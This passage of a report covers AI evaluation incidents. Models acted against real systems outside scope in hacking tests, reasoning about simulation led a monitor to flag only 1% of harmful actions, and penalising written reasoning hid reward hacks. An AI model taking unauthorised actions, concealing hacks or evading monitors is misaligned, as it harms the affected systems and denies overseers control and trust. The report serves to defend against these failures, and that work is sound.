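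Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% after Anthropic added a record showing that the company was years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake, so the simulation can't establish how often these models would do the same to systems they believed were real. Anthropic adds that its automated auditor tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than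 a fixed test would give.

Atari researchers had no containment problem, because nothing an agent did in the emulator could reach another machine. The incidents suggest that testers running a hacking test should never rely on the model's belief about where it is. Telling the model that it has no internet access provides no protection, and if that is false, it may make the model more reckless. Testers need to confirm before each run that the environment can't reach the outside world, and stop the run automatically if a connection succeeds. Anthropic has since added live monitors that do this.

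The prompts should also state which systems are in scope. None of the four did. But a reminder of scope alone is not enough. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A working way to abandon the task would have helped too. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so.

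These precautions apply even when testers grant internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own incidents from the one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Realistic tests make the problem harder, because a model used to convincing imitations has more reason to assume a real system is another imitation. Anthropic notes that much of its training takes place in simulations, which may bias models towards that assumption when they are unsure.

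### Penalising what a model writes

Reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily have exposed the worst incident. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation made them look permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Testers should run some monitors on actions alone.

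A model's written reasoning is still valuable evidence, and a developer can destroy it by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer report.

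| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have seen reward hacking appear to fall by more than half when it was probably increasing. If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 per 100 original hacks. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, although the evidence comes from very few runs.

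METR had warned of this effect when it advised developers to repair a flawed grader instead of penalising the hacks that a monitor catches. Google's experiment did not test evaluation awareness, but the same reasoning applies. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it might be in a test, the model could write this less often while remaining just as aware. Atari offers no guidance on this problem, because its agents produced no reasoning to penalise and researchers learned about exploits by watching them play. With a language model, a developer can use a suspicious passage to find the flaw in a task, then repair the task and train on the corrected version without rewarding or penalising the passage.
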